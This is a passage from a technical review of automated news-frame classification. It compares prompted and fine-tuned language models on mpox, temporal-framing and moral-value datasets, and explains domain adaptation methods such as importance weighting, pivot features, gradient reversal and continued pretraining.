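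If the encoders had relied much less on cues that changed between issues, they should have lost less than the simpler methods. Suppose that a cue is right for 90 percent of articles on the old issue and 70 percent on the new one. A classifier that always follows the cue falls from 90 to 70 percent accuracy, while one that also gets half of the exceptions right falls from 95 to 85 percent. Since the encoders and the simpler methods had similar losses, the encoders' advantage probably came mostly from something else, such as recognising more of the words that express each frame. However, the encoders started from a higher score, so the same loss was a smaller share of it.

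The results of Tu and colleagues contradict the simple form of the view. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose between the third and tenth training passes, while its accuracy on MNLI hardly changed. Pretraining raised BERT's accuracy on the Quora questions by 8 points but lowered its accuracy on PAWS by 4 or 5.

This may be because HANS and PAWS concentrate on cases where one particular cue fails, while a new policy issue mixes such cases with many where the old cues still work. In-domain accuracy may therefore predict a model's average score on a new issue fairly well, but poorly predict its performance on articles that contradict a cue.

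### Prompted and trained models on mpox news

A prompted model isn't trained on the labelled corpus, so it can't have learned accidental cues from the corpus's labels. Kunjar and colleagues compared prompting with the alternatives on news about the 2022 mpox epidemic. They collected 3,314 articles from 131 outlets, and two of the researchers were the human coders. The models had to decide whether an article was really about mpox and mark which of seven frames it contained.

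Kunjar and colleagues tested the frame classifiers on 100 articles that both coders had labelled. They trained Naive Bayes and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) on another 400 articles. For BERT and its relative DeBERTa, they used 240 of those 400 for training and the other 160 for evaluation during development. They also prompted Llama, GPT-OSS (an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters) and Claude Sonnet 4 (a 2025 Anthropic model) without labelled examples.

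The main measure was Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for chance much as Krippendorff's alpha does. The human rows below compare the two coders. The other rows compare a model with the first author's final labels.

| Coder or model | Relevance, κ | Relevance, F1 | Frames, agreement | Frames, κ | Frames, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human coders, first round | 0.82 | 0.94 | 86% | 0.57 | 0.66 |
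| Human coders, second round | 0.97 | 0.99 | 95% | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.90 | 0.97 | 83% | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| BERT | 0.91 | 0.97 | 85% | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| DeBERTa | 0.95 | 0.98 | 86% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Llama, prompted | 0.81 | 0.94 | 81% | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 0.89 | 0.95 | 82% | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| GPT-OSS, prompted | 0.80 | 0.94 | 80% | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Claude, prompted | 0.88 | 0.96 | 87% | 0.63 | 0.72 |

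Naive Bayes did slightly better than Claude at classifying relevance. An article that mentions monkeypox five times is probably about monkeypox, so word frequency is good evidence of relevance and a more complex model can add little. For frames, the order was nearly reversed, with Claude first and Naive Bayes last.

Kunjar and colleagues conclude that human coding remains the most reliable method. But the second-round score overstates the coders' advantage, because they had discussed their disagreements by then and one of them supplied the reference labels. Claude matched those labels about as well as the coders had matched each other's labels before discussion.

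The averages hide large differences between frames. The next table gives kappa for each frame and leaves out the fine-tuned Llama, which was close to the prompted version on most of them.

| Frame | Share of articles | Coders, first round | Naive Bayes | BERT | DeBERTa | Llama | GPT-OSS | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual stigma and transmission routes | 38% | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
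| Epidemic preparedness and surveillance | 31% | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Broader health issues | 21% | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Public health failure | 19% | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Racial disparities and stigmatizing name | 12% | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Global relations | 10% | 0.39 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
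| Human-interest stories | 9% | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

DeBERTa was the best model on the two most common frames, and even Naive Bayes beat all three prompted models on sexual stigma and transmission, which has a distinctive vocabulary. The prompted models did best on rarer frames. If Global relations was as common in the training articles as in the test set, BERT had only about two dozen examples of it. Claude's lead may therefore be due as much to the shortage of training data as to being better at recognizing framing. Some of these figures are also based on very few articles, since a 9 percent share is only nine articles in the test set.

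The two smaller prompted models marked too many frames as present. GPT-OSS agreed with the reference labels 80 percent of the time, no more often than a program that always answered "absent". Kunjar and colleagues suggest that these models may lean towards answering "yes" or may not follow a long codebook closely. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or having a model check the answers made little difference overall.

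The study doesn't test transfer, because the training and test articles cover the same epidemic. This puts the prompted models at a disadvantage to the classifiers, which were trained on articles just like the test articles. With only 400 such articles, though, the classifiers' advantage was small.

### When there is more training data

Trained models did better in *Uncovering Temporal Framing in the News*, which had roughly 14,000 sentences for training. The task was to decide whether a sentence uses time to persuade, and if so in which of eight ways. "Inflation rose by 2% in 2024" is a plain report, but saying inflation "has been rising steadily for years, signaling policy failure" is an argument. Only about 11 percent of the sentences use time to persuade.

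| Model | Use | F1, any temporal frame | Macro F1, eight frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Prompted | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | Prompted | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | Prompted | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | Prompted | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion | Prompted | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | Prompted | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, 0.27 billion | Fine-tuned | 0.51 | 0.33 |
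| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Fine-tuned | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | Fine-tuned | 0.57 | 0.35 |

The rows for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen3 models show the effect of fine-tuning, because they compare each model with and without it. Fine-tuning more than doubled Llama's F1 score for detecting any temporal frame. On mpox news, fine-tuning the same Llama model added almost nothing, probably because there were so few training examples. Larger prompted models did better up to a point, but Qwen3 was no better at detection with 235 billion parameters than with 32 billion.

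The annotators judged that about two-thirds of the sentences GPT-5.2 marked as temporally framed were not. GPT-5.2 may have relied on time expressions as word cues, whether or not they were persuasive. But the annotators also followed conventions, such as ignoring quoted speech, that the fine-tuned models could learn from the labels. All the test sentences came from the same corpus as the training data, so it is unclear from the scores how much of the fine-tuned models' lead would remain on text from another newspaper.

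An early experiment suggests that a fine-tuned model's lead over GPT-4 can disappear on new subjects. In *Decoding News Narratives*, Pastorino, Sivakumar and Moosavi (2024) tested whether models could tell if a headline was framed at all. A fine-tuned FLAN-T5 with 783 million parameters was 79 percent accurate on gun violence headlines like those it had trained on, while OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) reached at most 67 percent on headlines from the same corpus. On 157 headlines about other subjects, FLAN-T5's accuracy fell to 69 percent and GPT-4's was 80 percent.

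The new headlines were probably easier to classify than the old ones, because the framed headlines came from a website that collects striking examples of framing and the rest came from mainstream news outlets. The definition of framing also changed. Under the gun violence labels, a headline was framed if it touched on one of nine aspects, such as politics or mental health, but the new labels required selective emphasis meant to steer the reader. FLAN-T5 may therefore have lost accuracy because it had learned the old definition, rather than because it relied on words about guns.

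In Touché's shared task on arguments, the fine-tuned models and the GPT-5.2 pipeline swapped ranks in the same way when they were tested on tweets.

### Surface patterns in prompted models

A prompted model can still rely on cues it learned during pretraining or instruction tuning. Pastorino and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to treat emotional language as framing. It labeled the headline "'Devastated' Tamera Mowry Confirms Niece Alaina Housley Died In Thousand Oaks Shooting" as framed, citing its emphasis on Mowry's emotional state. The annotators disagreed, as did GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. Emotional words often accompany slanted writing, but like many frame words, they are not enough to show that a text is framed.

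The wording of the prompt also affects the results. When Pastorino and colleagues rephrased their instruction without changing its meaning, GPT-4's F1 score for framed headlines fell from 0.65 to 0.47. Its accuracy rose slightly, from 58 to 61 percent, so the new wording mainly changed how often it answered "framed". Adding a definition of framing roughly halved the drop in F1. Similarly, Kunjar and colleagues found that a model gave different labels when it used a codebook it had written itself than when it used the human coders' codebook, even though the two looked much alike.

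Larger prompted models may be better at separating a frame from its usual subject. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Socio-Political Frames in Language Models* (Asghari and Nenno, 2025) tested Llama models on two ideas of authority, the strict father and the nurturing parent. Both are about parents, so a model that responds to the subject will confuse them. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 found the nurturing parent in 13 of 16 texts about strict fathers, while the 70-billion-parameter version found it in only 5. Some overlap is legitimate, since a father who checks his child's homework could fit either idea.

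But the larger model also detected the nurturing parent frame in 15 percent of texts written for unrelated frames, compared with 3 percent for the smaller model. Language models wrote most of the texts to fit a given frame, which probably made the frames more obvious than they would be in news.

The cue can also be a sentence pattern. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with a similar sequence of parts of speech. They fine-tuned the open model OLMo-2 on 21,606 examples in which each subject area had its own sentence pattern, then tested it with each subject area's usual pattern and with one from another area.

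| OLMo-2 size | Usual pattern | Usual pattern, key words replaced by opposites | Another area's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| 7 billion | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.40 |

The models recovered the expected answer almost as often when the key words had the opposite meaning, but far less often when the pattern was unfamiliar. The largest model was no better in this respect than the smallest. These models had learned the patterns in fine-tuning, so the result is about fine-tuned models, but instruction training could have the same effect on models that people only prompt.

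Shaib and colleagues therefore also tested existing models on tasks from a public collection of instructions. For each question, they treated the prompt wordings that led the model to a correct answer as familiar and the rest as unfamiliar, then replaced key words in both with synonyms. When classifying the sentiment of tweets, OLMo-2 had an accuracy of 0.85 with the familiar wordings and 0.48 with the unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.33 on both.

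These gaps are weaker evidence than those from the controlled experiment. Wordings that had already failed would probably fail again with synonyms, whatever caused the first failure. OLMo-2's score with the familiar wordings also fell to 0.46 when antonyms replaced the key words and to 0.15 when random words did. By Shaib and colleagues' criteria, that looks more like dependence on particular words than on sentence patterns. They also could not confirm that GPT-4o or Llama 4 had trained on these instructions, and they did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

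A frame classifier normally uses the same prompt for every article, so the pattern of the instruction can't explain why it labels one article Economic and another Legality, though it can affect how often the model chooses each label overall. Within a single run, the surface patterns that could mislead the model are those in the articles, such as emotional words.

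## Domain adaptation methods and their results on framing

Domain adaptation methods use text from a target domain, usually unlabelled, to improve a classifier trained on labels from another domain. For example, a researcher might have thousands of news articles coded for frames and want to classify forum posts, which are easy to collect but take a lot of work to code. Whether the uncoded posts can help depends on what stays the same between news and forums, and each method makes its own assumption about that.

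### A bound on the error in a new domain

Much of the theory rests on a theorem that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It covers labels with two values, such as whether or not a text has the Economic frame. For every classifier,

target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

plus an allowance for estimating d from a limited sample.

The term d measures how different the two domains look to classifiers of the kind in use. Take any two such classifiers and find how often they disagree with each other in each domain. The largest gap between those two rates, over all possible pairs, is ½d. Nobody can check every pair, so researchers train a classifier to tell source texts from target texts and use its errors:

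estimate of d = 2 × (1 − share of source texts it gets wrong − share of target texts it gets wrong)

If a classifier trained to tell the two domains apart mislabels 20 percent of the texts from each, the estimated divergence is 1.2, which adds 0.6 to the bound on error in the new domain. If the classifier does no better than chance, the estimate is about zero. The estimate requires no frame labels, but it tends to be too low. The bound is also very loose. When Ben-David and colleagues moved a sentiment classifier from book reviews to clothing reviews, the divergence term alone was well above one half, so the bound gave no guarantee. The theorem is more useful for identifying which quantities have to be small.

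The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target errors that any single classifier of that kind could achieve. Ben-David and colleagues treat it as negligible for product reviews, because a classifier that gives positive words high weights and negative words low ones should work for both books and kitchenware.

There is no such assurance for frames. Suppose two domains contain exactly the same texts, but two teams of coders label 20 percent of them differently. For example, one team codes "Illegal workers depress wages" as Economic and the other doesn't. Every classifier is wrong about each text the teams disagree on in at least one domain, so λ is at least 0.2. But d is zero because the texts are identical, so no amount of unlabelled text would reveal the problem. Measuring λ requires target labels, and Ben-David and colleagues point out that a researcher with enough of them wouldn't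 need to adapt a source classifier.

λ also depends on what the classifier can take in. In the earlier example of two newspapers, articles containing "wages" were Economic 90 percent of the time in one and half the time in the other. A classifier that sees only the word has to treat all these articles alike. The best it can do is to call them all Economic, for errors of 10 and 50 percent, so λ is 0.6. For a classifier that reads the whole article, λ could be zero. The trade-off is that a more flexible kind of classifier offers more pairs that might disagree, which can make d larger.

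### Weighting the source articles

Importance weighting keeps the source labels but counts each source text according to how typical it is of the target:

weight of text x = P_target(x) / P_source(x)

These weights make the average loss over source texts equal the average loss over target texts, so training on source texts minimises the error on target texts. To estimate the weights, a researcher trains a classifier on equal numbers of source and target texts to predict which domain a text comes from. If the domain classifier gives a source article a probability p of being from the target, the article's weight is p / (1 − p). The researcher then multiplies the article's loss by that weight when training the frame classifier.

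Suppose 1,000 source articles contain "wages", of which 900 are about pay in general and 100 are about the hard lives of particular workers. If the target has equal numbers of each, the articles about pay get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and the articles about particular workers get 0.5/0.1, or 5. The 100 exceptions to the word cue then supply half of the total weight. But this makes the classifier depend heavily on those 100 articles, and by the usual formula (the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares), the weighted set is equivalent to only 360 equally weighted articles.

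Importance weighting assumes covariate shift, in which the mix of texts changes between domains but the correct label for a given text does not. It also assumes that the source contains some of every kind of text in the target. A source of left-leaning climate coverage, for example, would have none of the individualistic stories that Otmakhova and Frermann found in right-leaning coverage. Weighting may also have little effect on a model large enough to memorise its training labels, as Sagawa and colleagues found.

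*Do Language Models Understand Morality?* (2024) describes L2AF, a domain adaptation method for detecting moral values in tweets. A second network gives more weight to source tweets whose language resembles the target's. L2AF did better than earlier methods when tested across parts of a single Twitter corpus, a smaller change of domain than going from newspapers to forums.

### Pivot features

Weighting can't help with a word that never occurs in the source. *Domain Adaptation with Structural Correspondence Learning* (Blitzer, McDonald and Pereira, 2006) addressed this problem for part-of-speech tagging, which marks each word as a noun, adjective and so on. The labelled text came from the *Wall Street Journal*, and the target text was abstracts of biomedical papers. A tagger trained on the newspaper mistook "signal" in "normal signal transduction" for an adjective.

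They used pivot features, which are features that are common in both domains and behave the same way in each. One such feature is that the next word is "required". In the abstracts, "signal" often comes before "required", "from" or "for", and in the newspaper so do nouns such as "investment" and "jail". The method turns this resemblance into new features:

1. Choose the pivots. Blitzer and colleagues used words that occurred more than 50 times in both domains.
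2. For each pivot, train a linear classifier on unlabelled text from both domains to predict from the other features whether the pivot is present.
3. Put the weights of all these classifiers side by side in a matrix and use singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in which they vary, to compress them into a few dozen numbers per feature.
4. Add the resulting values to each example's original features and train on the source labels.

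In framing, for example, forum users might write "paycheck" where journalists write "wages". If both words tend to occur near "jobs" and "economy", they get similar values, and what the classifier learned about one carries over to the other.

The method assumes that the pivots keep the same relation to the label. This is safe in grammar, because adjectives seldom come right before "required" in any kind of English, but less safe for frames. "Cost" might look like a good pivot for the Economic frame, but "the human cost of deportation" is about morality or quality of life.

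With 40,000 labelled newspaper sentences and no labelled abstracts, the pivots raised accuracy from 87.9 to 88.9 percent overall, and from 68.4 to 72.0 percent on words the tagger had never seen in training. The target domain also had a small concept shift. The biomedical annotators gave 1.8 percent of the test words one of two tags that the newspaper's annotators didn't have, so a tagger trained only on newspaper labels gets all of those words wrong.

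### Gradient reversal

Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, tried to reduce the divergence term directly by training a network to represent texts from both domains in the same way. In this network, a feature extractor turns each text into a vector. A label predictor uses the vector to predict the frame, and a domain classifier uses the same vector to predict whether the text comes from the source or the target.

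Source texts train all three parts, and unlabelled target texts train the extractor and the domain classifier. The label predictor and the domain classifier each learn to do their own job better. The extractor learns to help the first and hinder the second. At each step its weights change by

−μ × (gradient of the frame loss − c × gradient of the domain loss)

where μ is the step size and c sets how much the domain matters. The minus sign before c is the whole trick. Ganin and Lempitsky implemented it as a layer between the extractor and the domain classifier that passes the vector forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −c on the way back, so ordinary training software can handle the rest. If training succeeds, the domain classifier is reduced to guessing, and the vectors no longer reveal whether a text is a news article or a forum post. Ideally the extractor would drop "officials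 said" and "lol" and keep whatever indicates the frame.

The method assumes covariate shift in the vectors, meaning that texts with the same vector should get the same label regardless of domain. Training tests this assumption only on the source domain. The theorem's λ depends on the representation, so alignment can reduce d while increasing λ.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) gave an extreme example in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, in which each text is represented by a single number. Source texts lie between −1 and 0 and are positive above −0.5, while target texts lie between 1 and 2 and are positive below 1.5. The rule "positive between −0.5 and 1.5" classifies all of them correctly. Adding 1 to every source number and subtracting 1 from every target number spreads both domains evenly between 0 and 1, so no domain classifier can separate them.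 But numbers above 0.5 are now positive in the source and negative in the target, and numbers below 0.5 are the reverse, so any rule's error rates on the two domains add up to 100 percent.

### What alignment costs when frame proportions differ

Aligned representations also cause errors whenever a frame is more common in one domain than in the other. For example, the Crime and punishment frame appears in 13.5 percent of news articles about immigration but 0.5 percent of those about same-sex marriage.

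If the vectors have the same distribution in both domains, so do the predictions. Let q be the share of articles that the classifier labels as crime, which must be the same for both issues. Its error rate on each issue is at least the gap between q and the true share, because that many labels have to be wrong. In percentage points,

error on immigration + error on same-sex marriage ≥ |13.5 − q| + |q − 0.5| ≥ 13

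A classifier that is perfect on immigration has a q of 13.5, so it marks about 588 of the 4,356 articles on same-sex marriage as crime stories, when only 20 are.

Zhao and colleagues proved a limit of this kind for every method that learns aligned representations. Their formula measures the distance between the proportions differently and gives only 2.9 points here. The 13 points come from a simpler and tighter version in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019), which studies classifiers that must give two groups of people positive results at the same rate.

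The same argument applies to all fifteen frames together. The mix of frames for same-sex marriage differs from that for the other issues by about 32 points, so even with perfect alignment, the error rates on the source and target would total at least that much. Current classifiers are well above that minimum. The RoBERTa model that Khanehzar and colleagues trained on other issues was wrong about 31 percent of the articles on same-sex marriage, not counting its errors on the source issues. Most of an aligned classifier's errors probably have causes other than the difference in label proportions.

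In practice alignment is only partial, and a little may help even when more would do harm. Zhao and colleagues used gradient reversal to train networks to adapt between digit-image datasets with different label proportions. Target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while source accuracy kept rising. This fits the theory, although other kinds of overfitting could produce a similar curve. A developer without target labels couldn't see the peak, and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

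*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods of this type "fundamentally flawed" when label proportions differ. It proposes aligning the domains within each label instead, so that crime stories on one issue resemble crime stories on the other, even if one issue has more of them. This requires some estimate of the labels in the target domain, which are what the classifier was supposed to predict in the first place.

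### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining also adapts an encoder to target text, but without a domain classifier. It trains the encoder further on its original task, predicting hidden words, using text from the target domain before fine-tuning on labels. If a frame classifier is trained on source labels, the method assumes that when the encoder learns to represent a new word like a familiar one, both words indicate the same frame. It does not correct for changes in the proportions of the frames or in the coding rules.

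*Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) tested two versions of continued pretraining on eight classification tasks. The first used millions of documents from the same general domain as the task, and the second used only the task's own training texts, without their labels. The gains were largest where the target text was least like RoBERTa's original training text. When the task was to classify the purpose of citations in scientific papers, the first version raised F1 from 0.63 to 0.75.

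News already made up a large part of RoBERTa's pretraining data, and continued pretraining on 11.9 million more news articles made it slightly worse at predicting masked words in news. On detecting extremely partisan articles, the task closest to framing, F1 was 0.87 before continued pretraining, 0.88 after pretraining on the news articles and 0.90 after pretraining on the task's own texts. The test set had only 65 articles, so one article changes the score by about 0.015, and scores varied by more than 0.05 between training runs. Pretraining on the wrong domain is a clearer risk, since F1 fell to 0.76 after pretraining on computer science papers.

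Gururangan and colleagues fine-tuned all their models on labels from the target task, so their results don't show how well continued pretraining helps a classifier trained on labels from one domain work in another. The benefit would probably be small for frames in newspapers, but it might be larger for forum posts or parliamentary speeches.

### From news articles to forum posts

Hartmann and colleagues tested gradient reversal on frame classification without using target-domain labels in training. They trained an LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads words in order, on 10,480 labelled sentences from the Media Frames Corpus. For the domain classifier, they also used 4,731 unlabelled forum posts. The test set was 692 posts labelled with the five most frequent frames.

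| Model | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, news labels only | 0.521 | 0.503 |
| LSTM, plus labelled tweets and argument ratings | 0.534 | 0.505 |
| LSTM with gradient reversal | 0.548 | 0.515 |

(Micro F1 pools the decisions for all frames, so common frames count for more.) Always predicting the most common frame would score 0.307.

Gradient reversal did better than adding labelled tweets by members of Congress, even though it used only unlabelled text. But its gain of 2.7 points is small for a test of this size, where sampling error could move a single score by 3 or 4 points. Comparing models on the same posts removes only some of that noise.

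The improvement also varied by frame. It was largest for Legality and for Crime and punishment, the two most common frames in the test, while the plain LSTM did better on Economic and Political. Policy prescription remained the hardest frame, with an F1 of 0.298 for the best model. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that posts with this frame tend to discuss particular policies, which differ across issues and platforms.

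Some of the mistakes that gradient reversal corrected seem to come from word cues. The plain LSTM labelled both "Gun control is about preventing such security risks" and a sentence about "using violent means to stop a crime" as Economic. Hartmann and colleagues think these errors came from the financial senses of "risks" and "means". The network with gradient reversal labelled both sentences correctly. Two sentences are only an illustration, but they fit the purpose of the method, since "risks" is presumably a far more reliable sign of the Economic label in news than in arguments about guns.

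### Five framing datasets with labels

Results differ when classifiers have a stronger encoder and some target labels. *A Two Stage Adaptation Framework for Frame Detection via Prompt Learning* (Mou, Wei and colleagues, 2022) compared several ways of using the Media Frames Corpus to improve classifiers on five smaller framing datasets. Every method in the main comparison also trained on labels from the target dataset, so the paper tested whether 31,960 labelled news articles from the corpus help a researcher who already has some labelled target texts.

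Plain fine-tuning trained BERT on the target labels alone. The adversarial method fine-tuned BERT on both source and target labels, and used gradient reversal to discourage it from encoding which policy issue a news article was about. The table gives micro F1.

| Target dataset | Plain fine-tuning | Adversarial transfer | Pivots and prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines on gun violence | 0.831 | 0.815 | 0.853 |
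| Politicians' tweets | 0.654 | 0.599 | 0.664 |
| Immigration tweets, general frames | 0.744 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| Immigration tweets, narrow frames | 0.602 | 0.609 | 0.626 |
| Forum posts | 0.809 | 0.758 | 0.813 |

Adversarial transfer did worse than plain fine-tuning on four of the five datasets, and by macro F1 it did worse on all five, by 4 to 15 points. This is consistent with the results of Hartmann and colleagues, because their LSTM had no labelled forum posts to train on and could benefit from unlabelled ones, whereas BERT had several hundred labelled posts and little to gain from news.

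Gradient reversal explains only part of the losses. Training BERT on both datasets without it also gave lower scores than plain fine-tuning on three of the five, including the forum posts, where it scored 0.785. Mou and colleagues attribute this to the fact that it is difficult to pursue several objectives at once when the datasets are so different. Joint training did help with arguments when Feger and colleagues combined 16 datasets, but they tested on a dataset whose labels were not used in training.

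The adversarial method clearly beat plain fine-tuning only once, in separate tests on tweets about single issues that the news corpus lacks. It scored 0.646 on tweets about the Islamic State, compared with 0.539 for plain fine-tuning, but scored well below plain fine-tuning on abortion and the Affordable Care Act.

The last column of the table gives the results of a method that Mou and colleagues designed. It trains BERT on the news corpus and then reuses the trained model for each target, so it never trains on both datasets at once. It improves on plain fine-tuning by 0.3 to 2.4 points.

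In the first stage they select 50 pivot words for each frame, using pointwise mutual information:

score of word w for frame F = log( frequency of w in texts with F / frequency of w in all texts )

They hide half of the pivots in each article, along with a tenth of the other words, and train BERT to predict which pivot, if any, belongs in each gap. They then train it to predict frames using prompts, which here are strings of adjustable vectors placed around the text, followed by a gap. The network compares its prediction for the gap with the name of each frame. Each issue has its own prompt, and new issues use a shared prompt, which is trained with gradient reversal to keep information about the issue out of it.

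This method transfers word cues by design. Its pivots are the words most strongly associated with each frame in the source domain. Mou and colleagues give "cost", "wage" and "economy" as examples of the pivots they want, but their formula doesn't separate these from words tied to a particular issue, such as "cigarette" for the Health and safety frame. Blitzer and colleagues required their pivots to be common in both domains, whereas Mou and colleagues choose theirs from the source domain alone.

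Their error analysis supports this. They found that their method was more prone than the others to what they call overgeneralising, where a word that usually goes with a frame misleads the model in another context. For example, it labelled a tweet about American bombs that "aren't yet falling on Syria" as "Security". They say the pivots can mislead the model most when two frames are closely related, such as "Legality" and "Crime and punishment".

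The higher scores and the extra errors are compatible, since most frame words are real evidence and a model that has learned more of them will be right more often. Leaving out the pivot training lowered average micro F1 from 0.741 to 0.726, and leaving out gradient reversal lowered it to 0.732. These differences are small, and a method built this way probably won't fix cases where the usual cue points to the wrong frame.

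### Recent results on moral values

The newest comparisons concern moral values, which pose a similar problem because a text can appeal to a value without naming it. Moral foundations theory, a framework from psychology, sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Classifiers for these labels can fail almost completely in a new domain. *Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on tweets detected only 4 percent of the Reddit comments about care and 1 to 2 percent of those about authority. Transfer from Reddit to Twitter was less damaging, with a Reddit-trained model detecting 21 percent of the tweets about authority.

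Researchers have tried most of the standard domain adaptation methods. *Automatic Detection of Moral Values in Music Lyrics* (2024) uses gradient reversal to adapt BERT classifiers, trained on about 36,000 social media posts, to song lyrics. Fu and Rizoiu (2026), in *Less Is Moral*, use no text from the target domain. Their system, CHARM, fine-tunes Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) on moral labels and adds information they expect to hold across domains, including passages that annotators highlighted as reasons for a label, hate speech labels, and scores from a dictionary of words about seven kinds of cooperation, such as family and reciprocity.

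They compare it with Mformer, a set of RoBERTa classifiers fine-tuned on labelled tweets, Reddit comments and news, and with MoVa, a prompting method from Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025). The measure is AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random text with the label higher than a random text without it, so 0.5 is chance.

| Texts | In the fine-tuned models' training data? | Mformer | CHARM | MoVa |
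|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | Yes | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Reddit comments | Yes | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| News | Yes | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Debate arguments | No | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Everyday social rules | No | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Rules about chatbot replies | No | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Psychologists' short scenarios | No | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Brazilian Instagram comments | No | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

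The fine-tuned models, Mformer and CHARM, both beat the prompted model, MoVa, on the sources they had trained on. On new sources, Mformer fell behind MoVa and CHARM was about level with it. The new texts also seem easier. Without the Brazilian comments, MoVa's average rises from 0.75 on the first three rows to 0.84 on the next four, and familiarity can't explain the rise because MoVa had no training data. Mformer's average falls from 0.82 to 0.77 on the same texts. Since these texts seem easier, the drop understates how much performance Mformer lost by leaving its training domains.

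The Brazilian row makes CHARM look better than it should, because CHARM's training data included some tweets in Portuguese. AUC also doesn't capture one of the main problems in a new domain, because it measures only whether a classifier ranks texts correctly. A model that finds only 4 percent of the relevant comments could still have a good AUC if its threshold were too high.

The dictionary contributed most to CHARM's results on new domains. Without it, F1 fell from 0.54 to 0.43 on debate arguments and from 0.67 to 0.50 on the psychologists' scenarios, although the second set has only 132 texts. The dictionary is itself a list of word cues, but it may help because other researchers compiled it for another purpose, so its words are not tied to the labels of any one training set.

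The wording of a prompt can affect results as much as any of these methods. Chen and colleagues found that asking GPT-4o-mini about all five foundations in one request, instead of one at a time, raised F1 on Reddit comments from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for purity. Adding definitions or a few labelled examples to the prompt did not significantly improve results further.

### What a few target labels are worth

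A researcher who can label some target texts has to decide how much to rely on them and how much on the source. Ben-David and colleagues considered classifiers that minimise a mixture of the two errors:

α × error on target labels + (1 − α) × error on source labels

The best α depends on the number of labels from each domain, the complexity of the classifier and the distance between the domains, which is ½d + λ. Their sentiment classifier has 1,600 word features, and the distance is 0.715. The theory implies that the classifier should be trained only on target texts once more than 1,601 / 0.715², or about 3,130, of them are labelled, however large the source dataset is. With 500 target texts and 10,000 source texts, each target text should count about three times as much as a source text.

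Concept shift lowers the threshold. If coders' rules differed enough to make λ 0.2, the distance would be 0.915 and the threshold about 1,910. These numbers come from a loose bound for a simple classifier, so nobody should apply them to BERT. The finding that the threshold falls is more reliable than the specific numbers, because adding more source labels that follow different rules can't fix the errors those labels cause.

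Part-of-speech tagging suggests how much labelled text from the new domain could help. Blitzer and colleagues' tagger was 94.5 percent accurate when trained on only 500 labelled biomedical sentences, compared with 88.9 percent when trained on 40,000 newspaper sentences plus pivots. At most 1.8 points of that difference can be due to the two new tags. Using everything together gave 96.1 percent. But 500 articles labelled for framing would provide only 500 primary frames, far fewer labels than the more than 11,000 labelled words in the 500 sentences.

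Mou and colleagues ran the equivalent test for frames, with two, four or eight labelled training texts per frame and the same number for validation. One of their comparison methods, P-tuning, uses prompts with adjustable vectors but no news articles, so readers can compare the benefit of the news corpus with that of a few more labels. The table gives micro F1.

| Target dataset | P-tuning, 4 per frame | Pivots and prompts, 4 per frame | P-tuning, 8 per frame | Plain fine-tuning, all labels |
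|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines on gun violence | 0.485 | 0.532 | 0.568 | 0.831 |
| Politicians' tweets | 0.357 | 0.389 | 0.399 | 0.654 |
| Immigration tweets, general frames | 0.573 | 0.584 | 0.602 | 0.744 |
| Immigration tweets, narrow frames | 0.242 | 0.264 | 0.313 | 0.602 |
| Forum posts | 0.669 | 0.670 | 0.684 | 0.809 |

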